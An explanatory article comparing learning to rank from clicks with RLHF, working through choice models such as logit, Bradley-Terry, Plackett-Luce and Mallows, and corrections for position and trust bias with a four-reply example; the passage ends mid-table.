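# Learning Human Preferences from Choices Among Ranked Options, Compared with RLHF

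## Two ways to learn from people's choices

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. When someone picks one hotel from a page of hotels, or one of several answers to the same question, the choice gives a little evidence about which options they prefer. From many such choices, a model can learn to score each option, with higher scores for the ones people tend to choose. Search engines, shops and recommendation services use these scores to put existing items in a better order, which is called learning to rank. Companies that build chatbots use them to train the model that writes the answers, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

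Learning to rank is much older than RLHF. Haldar, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank At Airbnb*, trace learning from paired choices to a 1957 paper and its neural-network form to 1994. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, recount that RLHF started with simulated robots and Atari games around 2017. It reached language models about two years later. The statistics overlap so much that Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, treat web search and RLHF as a single problem of ranking a large pool of items from human feedback on a few at a time. A ranking system uses the learned scores to sort existing items, while RLHF uses them to train a model that can write anything.

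### A slate of four replies

Suppose a person types a question to an assistant and the screen shows four replies, A, B, C and D, from top to bottom, with appeal weights of 1, 2, 4 and 1. If only appeal mattered, people would pick each reply in proportion to its weight, so out of 800 people, about 100 would pick A, 200 B, 400 C and 100 D. Developers see only the picks and have to infer the weights from them. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2011), in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback*, make the same point about web search, where clicks can show that a user would have preferred a different order, but not by how much.

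| Term | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | $x$ | the person's question |
| Candidate | $y$ | any one of the replies |
| Slate | $(y_1, \dots, y_K)$ | A, B, C, D in that order, so $K = 4$ |
| Selection | $b$ | 3, if the person picks C |
| Score | $r(x, y)$ | the number a model gives a reply; in RLHF, the reward |
| Policy | $\pi(y \mid x)$ | the probability that the language model writes reply $y$ to the question |
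| Starting policy | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | the same probability before reinforcement learning begins |

### Ranking from logged selections

Airbnb, the lodging site, gives a clear case of a ranking system that learns from its own users. As Haldar and colleagues describe it, the process runs like this:

1. A guest enters a location, dates and the size of the party, which together make up the request. The current ranking model orders the available listings, and the guest sees a page of them.
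2. The guest looks through the page and may book something. Nobody has asked for an opinion.
3. The log keeps the search results and the booking.
4. Engineers pair the booked listing with listings from the same results that the guest did not book, and train a neural network to give the booked one the higher score.
5. On the next search the network scores each listing separately, and the site sorts them from the highest score to the lowest.

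The network scores existing listings, so it can move a good listing up the page but cannot add a missing one. Because it scores each listing separately, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of listings. Airbnb can therefore run it on the hundreds that remain after less compute-intensive stages have cut the pool down from millions. If the person in the four-reply example picks C, the same method yields three training pairs: C over A, C over B and C over D.

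Web search services usually count clicks. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) treats each click as a separate training example, even when several come from one search. A trial exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice describes Google's Navboost, which measures how often users clicked a given document for a given query over the previous 13 months. Google combines this measure with other signals into a single score that determines the document's rank.

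An earlier model ranked the candidates in all of these logs, and people tend to pick candidates near the top regardless of merit. This tendency is called position bias.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

An early version of RLHF for language models began with almost the same event as a search log, one pick from four options. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, proceeded as follows:

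1. They took a pretrained language model and drew four responses from it for each prompt.
2. A paid labeler, working from written instructions, read the prompt and the four responses and picked the best.
3. The dataset stored the prompt, the four responses and the position of the winner: $(x, y_0, y_1, y_2, y_3, b)$, counting from zero.
4. The researchers fitted a reward model to these records, so that $r(x, y)$ came out higher for responses of the kind labelers picked.
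5. The policy then wrote responses to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.
6. In some runs they went on collecting comparisons of the changed policy's responses and refitted the reward model.

During step 5 the policy does not chase the raw score. Its training reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

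The subtracted term grows when the policy gives a response far more probability than the starting model did. The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly because the reward model had been trained only on text from the starting policy and might score unfamiliar text inaccurately. They also relied on it to keep the writing coherent, since labelers in the style tasks judged only style.

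With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's story continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. The summarization models were trained on 60,000 comparisons and mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy.

Most later descriptions of RLHF follow the version that Ouyang and colleagues developed at OpenAI. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Labelers then ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, then used it to fine-tune the imitation-trained model through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The resulting model, InstructGPT, writes new text, and labelers preferred its largest version to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

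Each record in Ziegler's data, like one in the Airbnb log, contains a request, some candidates and the candidate that was chosen. But Ziegler's four candidates all came from one policy, and no earlier ranking had sorted them. The learned models are also used at different times. A ranking model runs on every search, whereas in the basic form of RLHF the reward model is used only during training, and the user sees whatever the policy writes.

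### Three questions that often run together

The common contrast between "learning from clicks" and RLHF combines three separate questions: where the feedback comes from, what the trained model outputs, and how training works. Answering one doesn't answer the others, so the two approaches are not opposite ends of a single scale.

**Where the feedback comes from.** Some feedback comes from users' ordinary activity, and the rest comes from people asked to judge. Thekumparampil and colleagues note that in web search, new systems learn from annotators' ratings of results. Google's RankEmbed ranking models use both search logs and human raters' scores, according to a court document quoted by Search Engine Journal. A developer can also train on one source and test on the other. The rankers in *RewardRank* (2025) learned from clicks on the Chinese search engine Baidu and were tested against human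 judges' relevance labels, which no model had been trained on.

RLHF can also learn from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart-shaped Love reactions that users of Meta's chatbot leave on about 0.1% of its messages. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety and trained a language model under a KL penalty. In a live test, the version that gave the most weight to Love reactions drew 28% more of them. They argue for learning from users because contractors who follow a guideline may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since their labelers had not written the prompts and could misread what the writer wanted. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) presents this kind of unsolicited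 feedback as a cheaper basis for RLHF.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, a second team at Meta (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They had both kinds of data but, unlike the first team, made annotators' comparisons the main reward because they could control the quality of the comparisons. They found user behavior noisy even after extensive filtering. Neither paper establishes which source is better. A 28% rise in Love reactions shows that training on a reaction produces more of it, but not that users are better served.

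Users can also act as judges. When a user asks a real question, ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert includes this interface among the ways to collect preference data.

**What the model outputs.** A model trained on clicks can output either an order over existing candidates or new text. *EAGER* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba that shows shoppers an ordered list of suggested search queries after they click on a product. The team used clicks on the suggestions to train a model that estimates whether a given shopper would click a given query. An ordinary ranking system would use this estimate only to sort candidates, but the team also made it part of the reward for a language model that writes new queries. A separate ranking model then chooses four queries to show from the new ones and candidates from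 two older sources.

**How training works.** Supervised learning fits a model to recorded examples. Reinforcement learning lets the model act, assigns a reward to what it did, and makes highly rewarded actions more likely. RLHF uses both, since supervised learning produces the reward model. A ranker can also use reinforcement learning. *Unified Off-Policy Learning to Rank* (2023) treats ranking from clicks as a decision process, so the standard algorithms apply. Nie and colleagues used scoring models to select responses for supervised fine-tuning. They thought users' behavior was too noisy for the main reward, but two of the models that helped with the selection predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up.

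Reinforcement learning does not require a learned score. The code editor Cursor suggests edits as a programmer types, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how acceptances and rejections train the suggestion model directly. In their simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion has an average reward of $p - 0.25$, so the model maximizes its reward by showing suggestions only when $p$ exceeds 0.25. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

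How much the training method matters depends on the system. When Yuan and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning stage from theirs, the share of cases in which at least one generated query matched the shopper's recorded interest barely changed, from 93.82% to 93.76%, but the score for following the company's display rules fell from 9.16 to 7.21. By the first measure, the system had learned nearly all it would about shoppers' interests in the supervised stage.

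### Pairs, winners and rankings

Types of feedback also differ in how much of a person's ranking they reveal. Four replies form six pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs each type of feedback puts in order.

| Kind of feedback | What the person provides | Example | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | the better of two candidates | C over A | 1 |
| Single winner | one pick from the slate | C | 3 |
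| Top $k$ | the best $k$ in order, here $k = 2$ | C, then B | 5 |
| Full ranking | every candidate in order | C, B, A, D | 6 |

A selection here means choosing a single winner. If a user picks C from A, B, C and D, we learn that they prefer C to the other three, but not how they rank A, B and D. Several clicks on one page are closer to an unordered top $k$. In an example from Shivaswamy and Joachims, a user who sees A, B, C, D and E and clicks C and D shows that they prefer those two to the rest, but not which of the two they prefer. Thumbs-up buttons, Love reactions and accepted code suggestions each concern one candidate at a time and involve no explicit comparison.

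Ranking several responses at once saves effort because the person reads the prompt only once. A full ranking of nine responses, the most that Ouyang and colleagues asked for, contains 36 pairs. These pairs are correlated, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together. Lambert observes that in practice almost everyone still trains on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, whatever form the original judgment took.

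A full ranking can also suggest a preference that doesn't exist. A and D have the same appeal weight, but a labeler who must rank all four replies has to put one above the other. If the labeler puts A higher, that ranking looks like a preference for A over D. Only many rankings, split about evenly, would show that the two replies appeal equally.

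## Models that turn choices into scores

Ranking models and reward models use numerical scores, but a log of selections records only which candidates were chosen. A choice model is a formula that gives the probability of each selection from the candidates' scores. Developers assume a formula, then look for the scores that make the logged selections most likely. Different formulas can produce different scores from the same selections, and sometimes a different ranking of the candidates.

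### Random utility

Most choice models start from the same picture of a decision. Each candidate $y_i$ has an average appeal, which is its score $r_i$, and a random amount $\varepsilon_i$ on top:

$$U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

The model adds random noise to each candidate's score, and the person picks the candidate with the highest total. Economists call this a random utility model. The noise can represent one person's inconsistency from day to day, or differences between people. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, McFadden uses the noise to represent everything about a home that affects the buyer but the researcher doesn't observe.

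To get probabilities out of this picture, we need a shape for the noise. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the chance of a draw below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Each candidate gets its own independent draw. Write $w_j = e^{r_j}$ and suppose candidate $i$'s total comes to $u$. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that every rival falls below $u$ is $\exp(-e^{-u}\sum_{j \neq i} w_j)$. Multiplying by the density of $i$'s own total at $u$ and adding up over all values of $u$ gives

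$$P(i \mid S) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w_i e^{-u} \exp\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_{j \in S} w_j\Big)\,du = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in S} w_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{r_j}},$$

where $S$ is the slate. This is the multinomial logit model. The appeal weights of the four replies are the $w_j$ in this formula, so A, B, C and D have scores of 0, 0.69, 1.39 and 0. The weights add up to 8, and the formula gives the split we started with: 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 12.5%. Adding the same constant to all four scores would change nothing, because only the differences matter.

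McFadden also proved the converse in 1974, according to the textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009). If choices follow the logit formula, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution. This distribution is attractive mainly because it gives a simple formula, and using it doesn't require believing that people's tastes really follow it. Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, give algorithms that recover the order of the candidates, except among those with nearly equal utilities, without knowing the noise distribution. They still assume that the noise is independent across candidates, has a limited variance and belongs to a broad family of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal.

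### Pairs and full rankings

With only two candidates, multinomial logit becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who in 1929 called the weights "playing strengths". Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. In the example, C beats A 80% of the time and B 67% of the time, while A and D split their contests evenly.

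The Plackett-Luce model extends the same formula to full rankings. Bengs and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Preselection Bandits under the Plackett-Luce Model*, describe it as a ranking built in stages. The person picks a winner by multinomial logit, sets it aside, picks again from what remains, and so on:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

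For the ranking C, B, A, D, the first pick has probability 4/8. With C gone, the remaining weights add up to 4, so B comes next with probability 2/4, and A then beats D with probability 1/2. Multiplying these gives the ranking a probability of 12.5%. The reverse ranking, D, A, B, C, has a probability of 0.6%. If the person names just the top two, we multiply only the first two factors, so "C, then B" has a probability of 25%.

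The formula holds even if people don't rank in stages. Drawing one Gumbel amount for each reply, adding it to the reply's score and sorting the totals produces exactly the same probabilities, a result that Fang and colleagues credit to Yellott (1977). The three formulas therefore agree. Across many Plackett-Luce rankings, for example, C ranks above A 80% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for the pair alone. So a developer can estimate one set of scores from pairs, single picks and rankings together, as long as the assumption behind all three formulas holds.

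### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under multinomial logit, the odds between two candidates are $w_i / w_j$. The rest of the slate cancels out. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this property an axiom in 1959. For any two slates $S$ and $S'$ that both contain $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{P(i \mid S')}{P(j \mid S')}.$$

Luce's choice axiom is a probabilistic version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the principle that a third option should not affect the preference between two others. Rodríguez explains in an online account of the logit model that Luce began with constant odds and derived the formula from them. One way to derive it is to choose any candidate as a reference and define every other candidate's weight as its odds against the reference. If those odds are the same on every slate, people's picks must divide in proportion to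 the weights. Bengs and Hüllermeier note that Plackett-Luce is the only ranking model that satisfies the axiom.

McFadden showed that if IIA holds, a researcher can estimate the scores from a sample of the available options. This is useful when the full set is too large to list, as with the millions of listings on a lodging site or the possible responses of a language model.

If we add a reply to the slate that differs from C by only a word or two, it also has a weight of 4, and the weights now add up to 12.

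| Reply | Original slate | With the copy, multinomial logit | With the copy, if people treat the two as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| B | 25% | 16.7% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Copy of C | – | 33.3% | 25% |
| D | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% |

When a copy of C is added, multinomial logit cuts B's share from 25% to 16.7%. But someone who preferred B to C has no reason to change their mind on seeing C twice. A person who likes C more than usual will also like the copy more than usual, but the formula gives the copy independent noise, so one reply gets two chances at a high total. In the last column, the odds of C against B fall from 2:1 to 1:1, which violates IIA.

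The traditional version of this example involves buses. In Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Nested logit models*, travelers choose between a car and an equally fast bus, and half of them drive. If the buses come in red and blue and the model counts each color as an option, the predicted share of drivers drops to a third. Real choices also violate the assumption. *Normalization of Consumer Valuations* describes violations as well documented, both in populations and in individuals. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 analysis that found them in many datasets.

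### When a language model's samples resemble each other

When a language model answers the same question four times, several of the answers may well differ only in wording. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that preferences about text cannot satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent to it.

A multinomial logit model can also rank options in the wrong order, as well as misestimate their shares. Suppose a slate contains A, B, D and three versions of C. Half the people still want C, but they split evenly among the three versions, so each version gets 16.7% of the picks while B keeps its 25%. A model fitted to these picks gives B a higher score than any version of C, although C has twice as many supporters as B.

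Xu and colleagues produced this reversal with a real reward model. They used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with short responses from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. It chose for conciseness 30% of the time and for informativeness 70% of the time, so it chose a GPT-4 response in about 70% of cases. When each training record held one response from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70% of test pairs. When each record held one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. This happened because the three GPT-4 responses split 70% of the choices, leaving each with about 23%, while the lone GPT-3.5 response got 30%. The mechanism doesn't depend on the prompt or on the annotators being simulated, but an experiment this limited is weak evidence of how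 often the reversal happens in practice.

They also worked out when the reversal occurs in a simple case. There are two types of message and two types of person, each of whom likes only one type of message. The language model writes the majority's type with probability $\zeta$, and each slate has $K$ messages. With unlimited data, for slates of three or more, training favors the minority's type if the majority's share of the population is below

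$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

$F$ is the average share of places that the majority's type fills on slates containing both types. If the language model writes that type 80% of the time and slates hold four messages, $F$ is about 66%, so even a 65% majority loses. The more often the language model already writes what most people want, the more those messages compete with each other. For pairs, $F$ is always one half, because a mixed pair has one message of each type, so a majority always wins. This is a good argument for the usual practice of comparing two responses at a time.

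*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that near-duplicate responses can still shift the scores that the standard method learns from pairs. The scores depend on each response's average win rate against all the others, and adding copies changes the mix of opponents. This shifts the scores when annotators disagree in ways that no single set of scores can reproduce. The paper's remedy keeps the Bradley-Terry model but gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the data. In a case study with language models as annotators, copies affected the weighted method much less than the standard one.

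### Letting similar candidates share their noise

A more direct remedy is to drop the assumption of independent noise. The nested logit model sorts candidates into groups and gives each group a similarity parameter $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. In a simple version, the probability that the person's pick comes from group $B$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{j \in B} e^{r_j/(1-\sigma)}\Big)^{1-\sigma},$$

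and within the group, candidate $i$ wins in proportion to $e^{r_i/(1-\sigma)}$. If C and its copy form a group and the other replies stand alone, the group's combined weight is $4 \times 2^{1-\sigma}$. At $\sigma = 0$ that is 8, and we are back at multinomial logit, with B at 16.7%. At $\sigma = 0.5$ it is about 5.7, and B gets 20.7%. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 the weight approaches 4, and B recovers its 25%. McFadden derived this limit: two equally good, perfectly similar options count as one. The data can determine $\sigma$, but somebody has to decide which candidates belong together. That is easy for homes in the same town and much harder for free text.

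The probit model doesn't need groups. It draws the noise for all candidates from a joint normal distribution, so the noise for any two can be correlated. If C and its copy are almost perfectly correlated, their totals rise and fall together and the copy adds no extra chance of winning. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, proposed a workable way to estimate such a model because they found IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". However, the probabilities no longer have a simple formula, and estimating the correlations requires richer data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the correlations can be learned from choices among three options but not from choices between two.

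### A model that uses only rank

All the models so far treat the size of a score gap as meaningful, but Mallows models use only the order of the options. They assume that the population has a central ranking and that people's rankings scatter around it. The probability that a person has ranking $\mu$ is proportional to $\phi^{d}$, where $d$ is the distance of $\mu$ from the central ranking and $\phi$, between 0 and 1, sets how widely the rankings scatter.

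The original Mallows model counts the pairs that stand in the wrong order. That distance gives no simple formula for a pick from a slate, since one has to add up the probabilities of all the rankings in which the chosen candidate comes first. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, solved this with a different distance, the reverse major index. Read a person's ranking from the top. Wherever a candidate stands directly above one that should precede it, add the number of places below the upper candidate. If the central ranking is C, B, A, D, swapping C and B costs 3, while swapping A and D costs only 1. The original distance charges 1 for either swap. Mistakes near the top therefore count for more, and the choice probability becomes

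$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{k_i}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{K-1}},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of candidates on the slate that the central ranking puts above $i$.

With $\phi = 0.5$, the shares are 53.3% for C, 26.7% for B, 13.3% for A and 6.7% for D. The first three shares are close to those from multinomial logit, but only because those replies' weights happen to halve at each step. If C's weight rose from 4 to 40, multinomial logit would raise its share to 91%. The Mallows shares would stay the same unless $\phi$ changed, because C would still be first. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025), which uses both models to train language models, suggests that ignoring the gaps between weights protects against noisy feedback. Ignoring them also loses information when the gaps are real. The central ranking also has to place either A or D above the other, just as a labeler's full ranking does.

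This model also violates IIA. The odds of C against A are 4 to 1 when B is on the slate and 2 to 1 when it isn't, because removing B moves A up a place. This violation doesn't solve the problem of near-copies, though. If the copy enters the central ranking just below C, B drops to third place and its share falls from 26.7% to 12.9%, a larger loss than under multinomial logit.

### Evidence that would separate the models

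Picks from one fixed slate cannot decide the matter, since multinomial logit can match any set of shares exactly. The slates have to vary.

The simplest way to test whether gaps matter is to compare pairs. In the example, Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A 80% of the time and B beats A 67% of the time. The Mallows formula with $\phi = 0.5$ predicts 67% for every pair. With about 200 comparisons of each pair, a difference of 13 percentage points would be about three standard errors from zero. A separate test is to add a near-copy of C to the options. If B's share doesn't change, both models are wrong, and nested logit or probit is the better choice.

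With real data, researchers usually fit the models to some slates and compare their predictions on others. Feng and Tang did this with a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They fitted the models to 4,000 people's top choices from one to three slates, then predicted the other 1,000 people's choices from many slates, most of which had not been used for fitting. Their rank-based model generally predicted better than multinomial logit, which overfitted, especially when it was fitted to the full slate alone. This is evidence for the rank-based model when slates vary little, but multinomial logit might do better on a log with a wide variety of slates.

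Feng and Tang say their model works best when the population roughly agrees on a ranking. For a divided population, they fit several groups, each with its own central ranking. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce a cycle, where most people prefer C to B, B to A and A to C. No single central ranking can reproduce one either. All these tests also assume that people read every reply before picking one.

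## Position, attention and the options nobody picked

On a real page, people usually start at the top and stop when something looks good enough. A logged selection therefore reflects attention as well as preference. If someone picks B and never scrolls down to C, the log still records B as chosen over C, even though they might have preferred C.

### Eye movements and clicks

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first one much more often. The researchers also rearranged some pages without telling the students. When they swapped the top two results, students still tended to click whichever came first. When they reversed all ten, students clicked lower on the page, so the content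 of the results mattered too.

The study suggests that position affects choices in two ways. People are less likely to look at results further down, and when they look at a result near the top, they judge it more favorably because the search engine put it there. Researchers call this second effect trust bias.

Joachims and colleagues proposed inferring from such data that a person prefers a clicked result to the unclicked results above it, which they have probably seen and passed over. If someone picks C from our slate, the rule gives C over A and C over B. It leaves out C over D because the person may never have reached D, whereas Airbnb's method would include that pair. The rule agreed roughly 80% of the time with judges who had compared the results directly.

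However, every pair the rule produces favors the result that appeared lower on the page, so a model trained on these pairs alone could satisfy all of them by reversing the original order. To avoid this, developers need an estimate of how often people look at each position.

### The examination hypothesis

Most corrections for position bias start from the examination hypothesis, which holds that a person clicks a candidate only if they look at it and find it relevant. In the simplest version, the position-based click model, the chance of looking depends only on the position. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, define it as a product, which in our notation is

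$$P(\text{click} \mid x, y, k) = \theta_k \, \rho(x, y).$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the examination probability, the chance that a person looks at position $k$, and $\rho(x, y)$ is the relevance of candidate $y$ to request $x$, the chance that someone who looks at the candidate will click it. Unlike multinomial logit, this model treats each candidate's click as a separate event. A person can click several candidates or none, so the click probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

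We can fit the four replies into this model by dividing their appeal weights by ten. Suppose everyone looks at the first reply, half look at the second, a quarter at the third and an eighth at the fourth.

| Reply | Relevance | Examination | Click rate | Clicks in 800 showings | Clicks divided by examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 80 | 160 |
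| C | 0.4 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 80 | 320 |
| D | 0.1 | 1/8 | 0.0125 | 10 | 80 |

A and D are equally relevant, and C is four times as relevant as either, but a ranker that only counted clicks would score A, B and C equally and D far lower.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The last column of the table recovers the original weights, in the ratio 1:2:4:1. It uses inverse propensity weighting, where "propensity" is another name for the examination probability. Let $c$ be 1 if the person clicks and 0 if not. Then the average of $c / \theta_k$ over many showings is

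$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right] = \frac{\theta_k \, \rho(x, y)}{\theta_k} = \rho(x, y).$$

Each click on C counts as four because, for each person who looked at C, three others did not. The same idea works inside a training loss. If $\ell(y)$ is the penalty for ranking a relevant candidate $y$ too low, the developer minimizes

$$\sum_{y} \frac{c(y)}{\theta_{k(y)}} \, \ell(y),$$

where $k(y)$ is the position at which the log shows $y$. On average this equals the loss that the developer would have computed from the true relevances. Unclicked candidates contribute nothing of their own, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether people rejected them or overlooked them. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* proved the general result, which requires that people have some chance of looking at every relevant candidate. If nobody ever scrolls to D, no weight can recover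 its relevance.

Many rankers learn from pairs of candidates, one clicked and one unclicked. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased LambdaMART*, therefore estimated two ratios for each position while training the ranker, one between clicks and relevance and one between non-clicks and irrelevance. They reported gains of 3–4% in the quality of the top result on a Yahoo benchmark with simulated clicks, and an improvement in a live test on the news search engine Jinri Toutiao.

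The second ratio cannot be exactly constant under the examination hypothesis, though. At the fourth position, a reply with relevance 0.1 goes unclicked 98.75% of the time and is irrelevant 90% of the time, a ratio of 1.10. If C were there instead, it would go unclicked 95% of the time and be irrelevant 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.58. The method is therefore a useful approximation when clicks follow the position-based model.

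### Variance and wrong propensities

Large weights make the estimates noisy. The variance of a single weighted click is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right) = \frac{\rho}{\theta_k} - \rho^2,$$

which is 0.09 for A and 0.79 for D, although the two replies are equally relevant. With only 80 showings, we'd expect D to get one click. About 37% of the time it would get none, and its estimated relevance would be 0. About 26% of the time it would get two or more, which would put its estimate level with B's true relevance or above it. Engineers often cap the weights to limit this noise. A cap of 4 would halve D's weight, and with it the estimate of D's relevance, so the cap trades variance for bias.

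The propensities can also be wrong for particular users. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, give the example of a query that only one person makes. That person looks at the second result 50% of the time, while the average user looks at it 40% of the time. Dividing the person's clicks by 0.4 instead of 0.5 overstates the result's relevance by 25%.

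A separate propensity for each user would remove the error, but users who rarely scroll would then produce very large weights. Niu and colleagues instead average the examination probabilities of the people who make each query, and prove that this gives lower variance. The overall average causes an error only when people differ both in how they browse and in what they search for.

### Estimating attention

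The most direct way to estimate the propensities is to shuffle the results. If each of our four replies appears equally often in each position, the average relevance at every position is 0.2, and the click rates by position are 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025. These rates are proportional to the examination probabilities, and training a ranker requires only their proportions. But shuffling deliberately shows some people worse results, so companies do it sparingly.

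Without shuffling, the existing ranking makes it hard to estimate how much position affects clicks. Suppose the system always shows the replies in the right order, C, B, A, D, and the click rates by position are 0.4, 0.1, 0.025 and 0.0125. If a developer attributes the whole decline to attention, the estimated propensities are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/32, and dividing the click rates by them makes all four replies appear equally relevant. The better the old ranker was, the more useful information this correction removes. Whether a log can separate relevance from examination at all is an identification question.

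In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026) avoid estimating propensities. They train a model to predict each item's old position from its features. The prediction error is the part of the position that those features don't explain, perhaps because the item was new or the ranker's data was noisy. They then multiply this error by each feature and add the products as inputs to the click model. The method needs the errors to be larger for some kinds of items than for others. Islam and colleagues found this pattern in common benchmark datasets and report better rankings than earlier corrections on benchmark and industrial data.

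### Trust bias

Inverse propensity weighting assumes that position only reduces clicks by reducing attention. Trust bias adds clicks, because people sometimes click a poor result that they would have passed over lower down. If $\tau_k$ is the chance that someone who looks at an irrelevant candidate in position $k$ clicks it anyway, the click rate becomes

$$\theta_k \big(\rho + (1 - \rho)\tau_k\big).$$

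Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 for the first position and zero for the others. A's click rate rises from 0.1 to 0.28. Everyone looks at the first position, so dividing by the examination probability leaves A's estimate at 0.28, and A moves ahead of B, whose estimate is 0.2. A correction for trust must subtract $\tau$ before rescaling: $(0.28 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2) = 0.1$. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) proved in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* that weighting alone cannot remove this bias, and proposed a correction of this form. It requires estimates of both trust and attention at each position.

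### How the corrections fare on real logs

Researchers have tested most of these methods on simulated clicks, often generated from the same model of behavior that the correction assumes. The methods have worked less well on real logs. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested standard corrections on search data released by Baidu. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve rankings as measured by experts' relevance labels. The choice of loss function and input features made a larger difference than the corrections did. A model can get better at predicting clicks just by learning how clicks fall off down the page, without learning anything new about the documents.

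Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, found something similar in 18 days of logs from the Chinese search engine Sogou. They measured rankings by nDCG, a score between 0 and 1 that is higher when the most relevant results are near the top. Over the top ten results, a model trained on raw clicks scored 0.867, and one trained with a standard correction for position bias scored 0.866. Methods that also tried to separate position from relevance did somewhat better near the top of the page, but the best of them scored only 0.868 over the top ten.

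They then replaced the clicks with labels from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which read a query with up to ten results and graded each result from 0 to 4. Labeling about 2.6 million query-document pairs this way took 7.6 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 52 hours when the model graded one document at a time. The researchers repeated the comparison on a private Baidu log. The table gives nDCG over the top three results.

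| How common the query is | Sogou, clicks | Sogou, model labels | Baidu, clicks | Baidu, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.583 | 0.578 |
| Middle | 0.695 | 0.780 | 0.615 | 0.633 |
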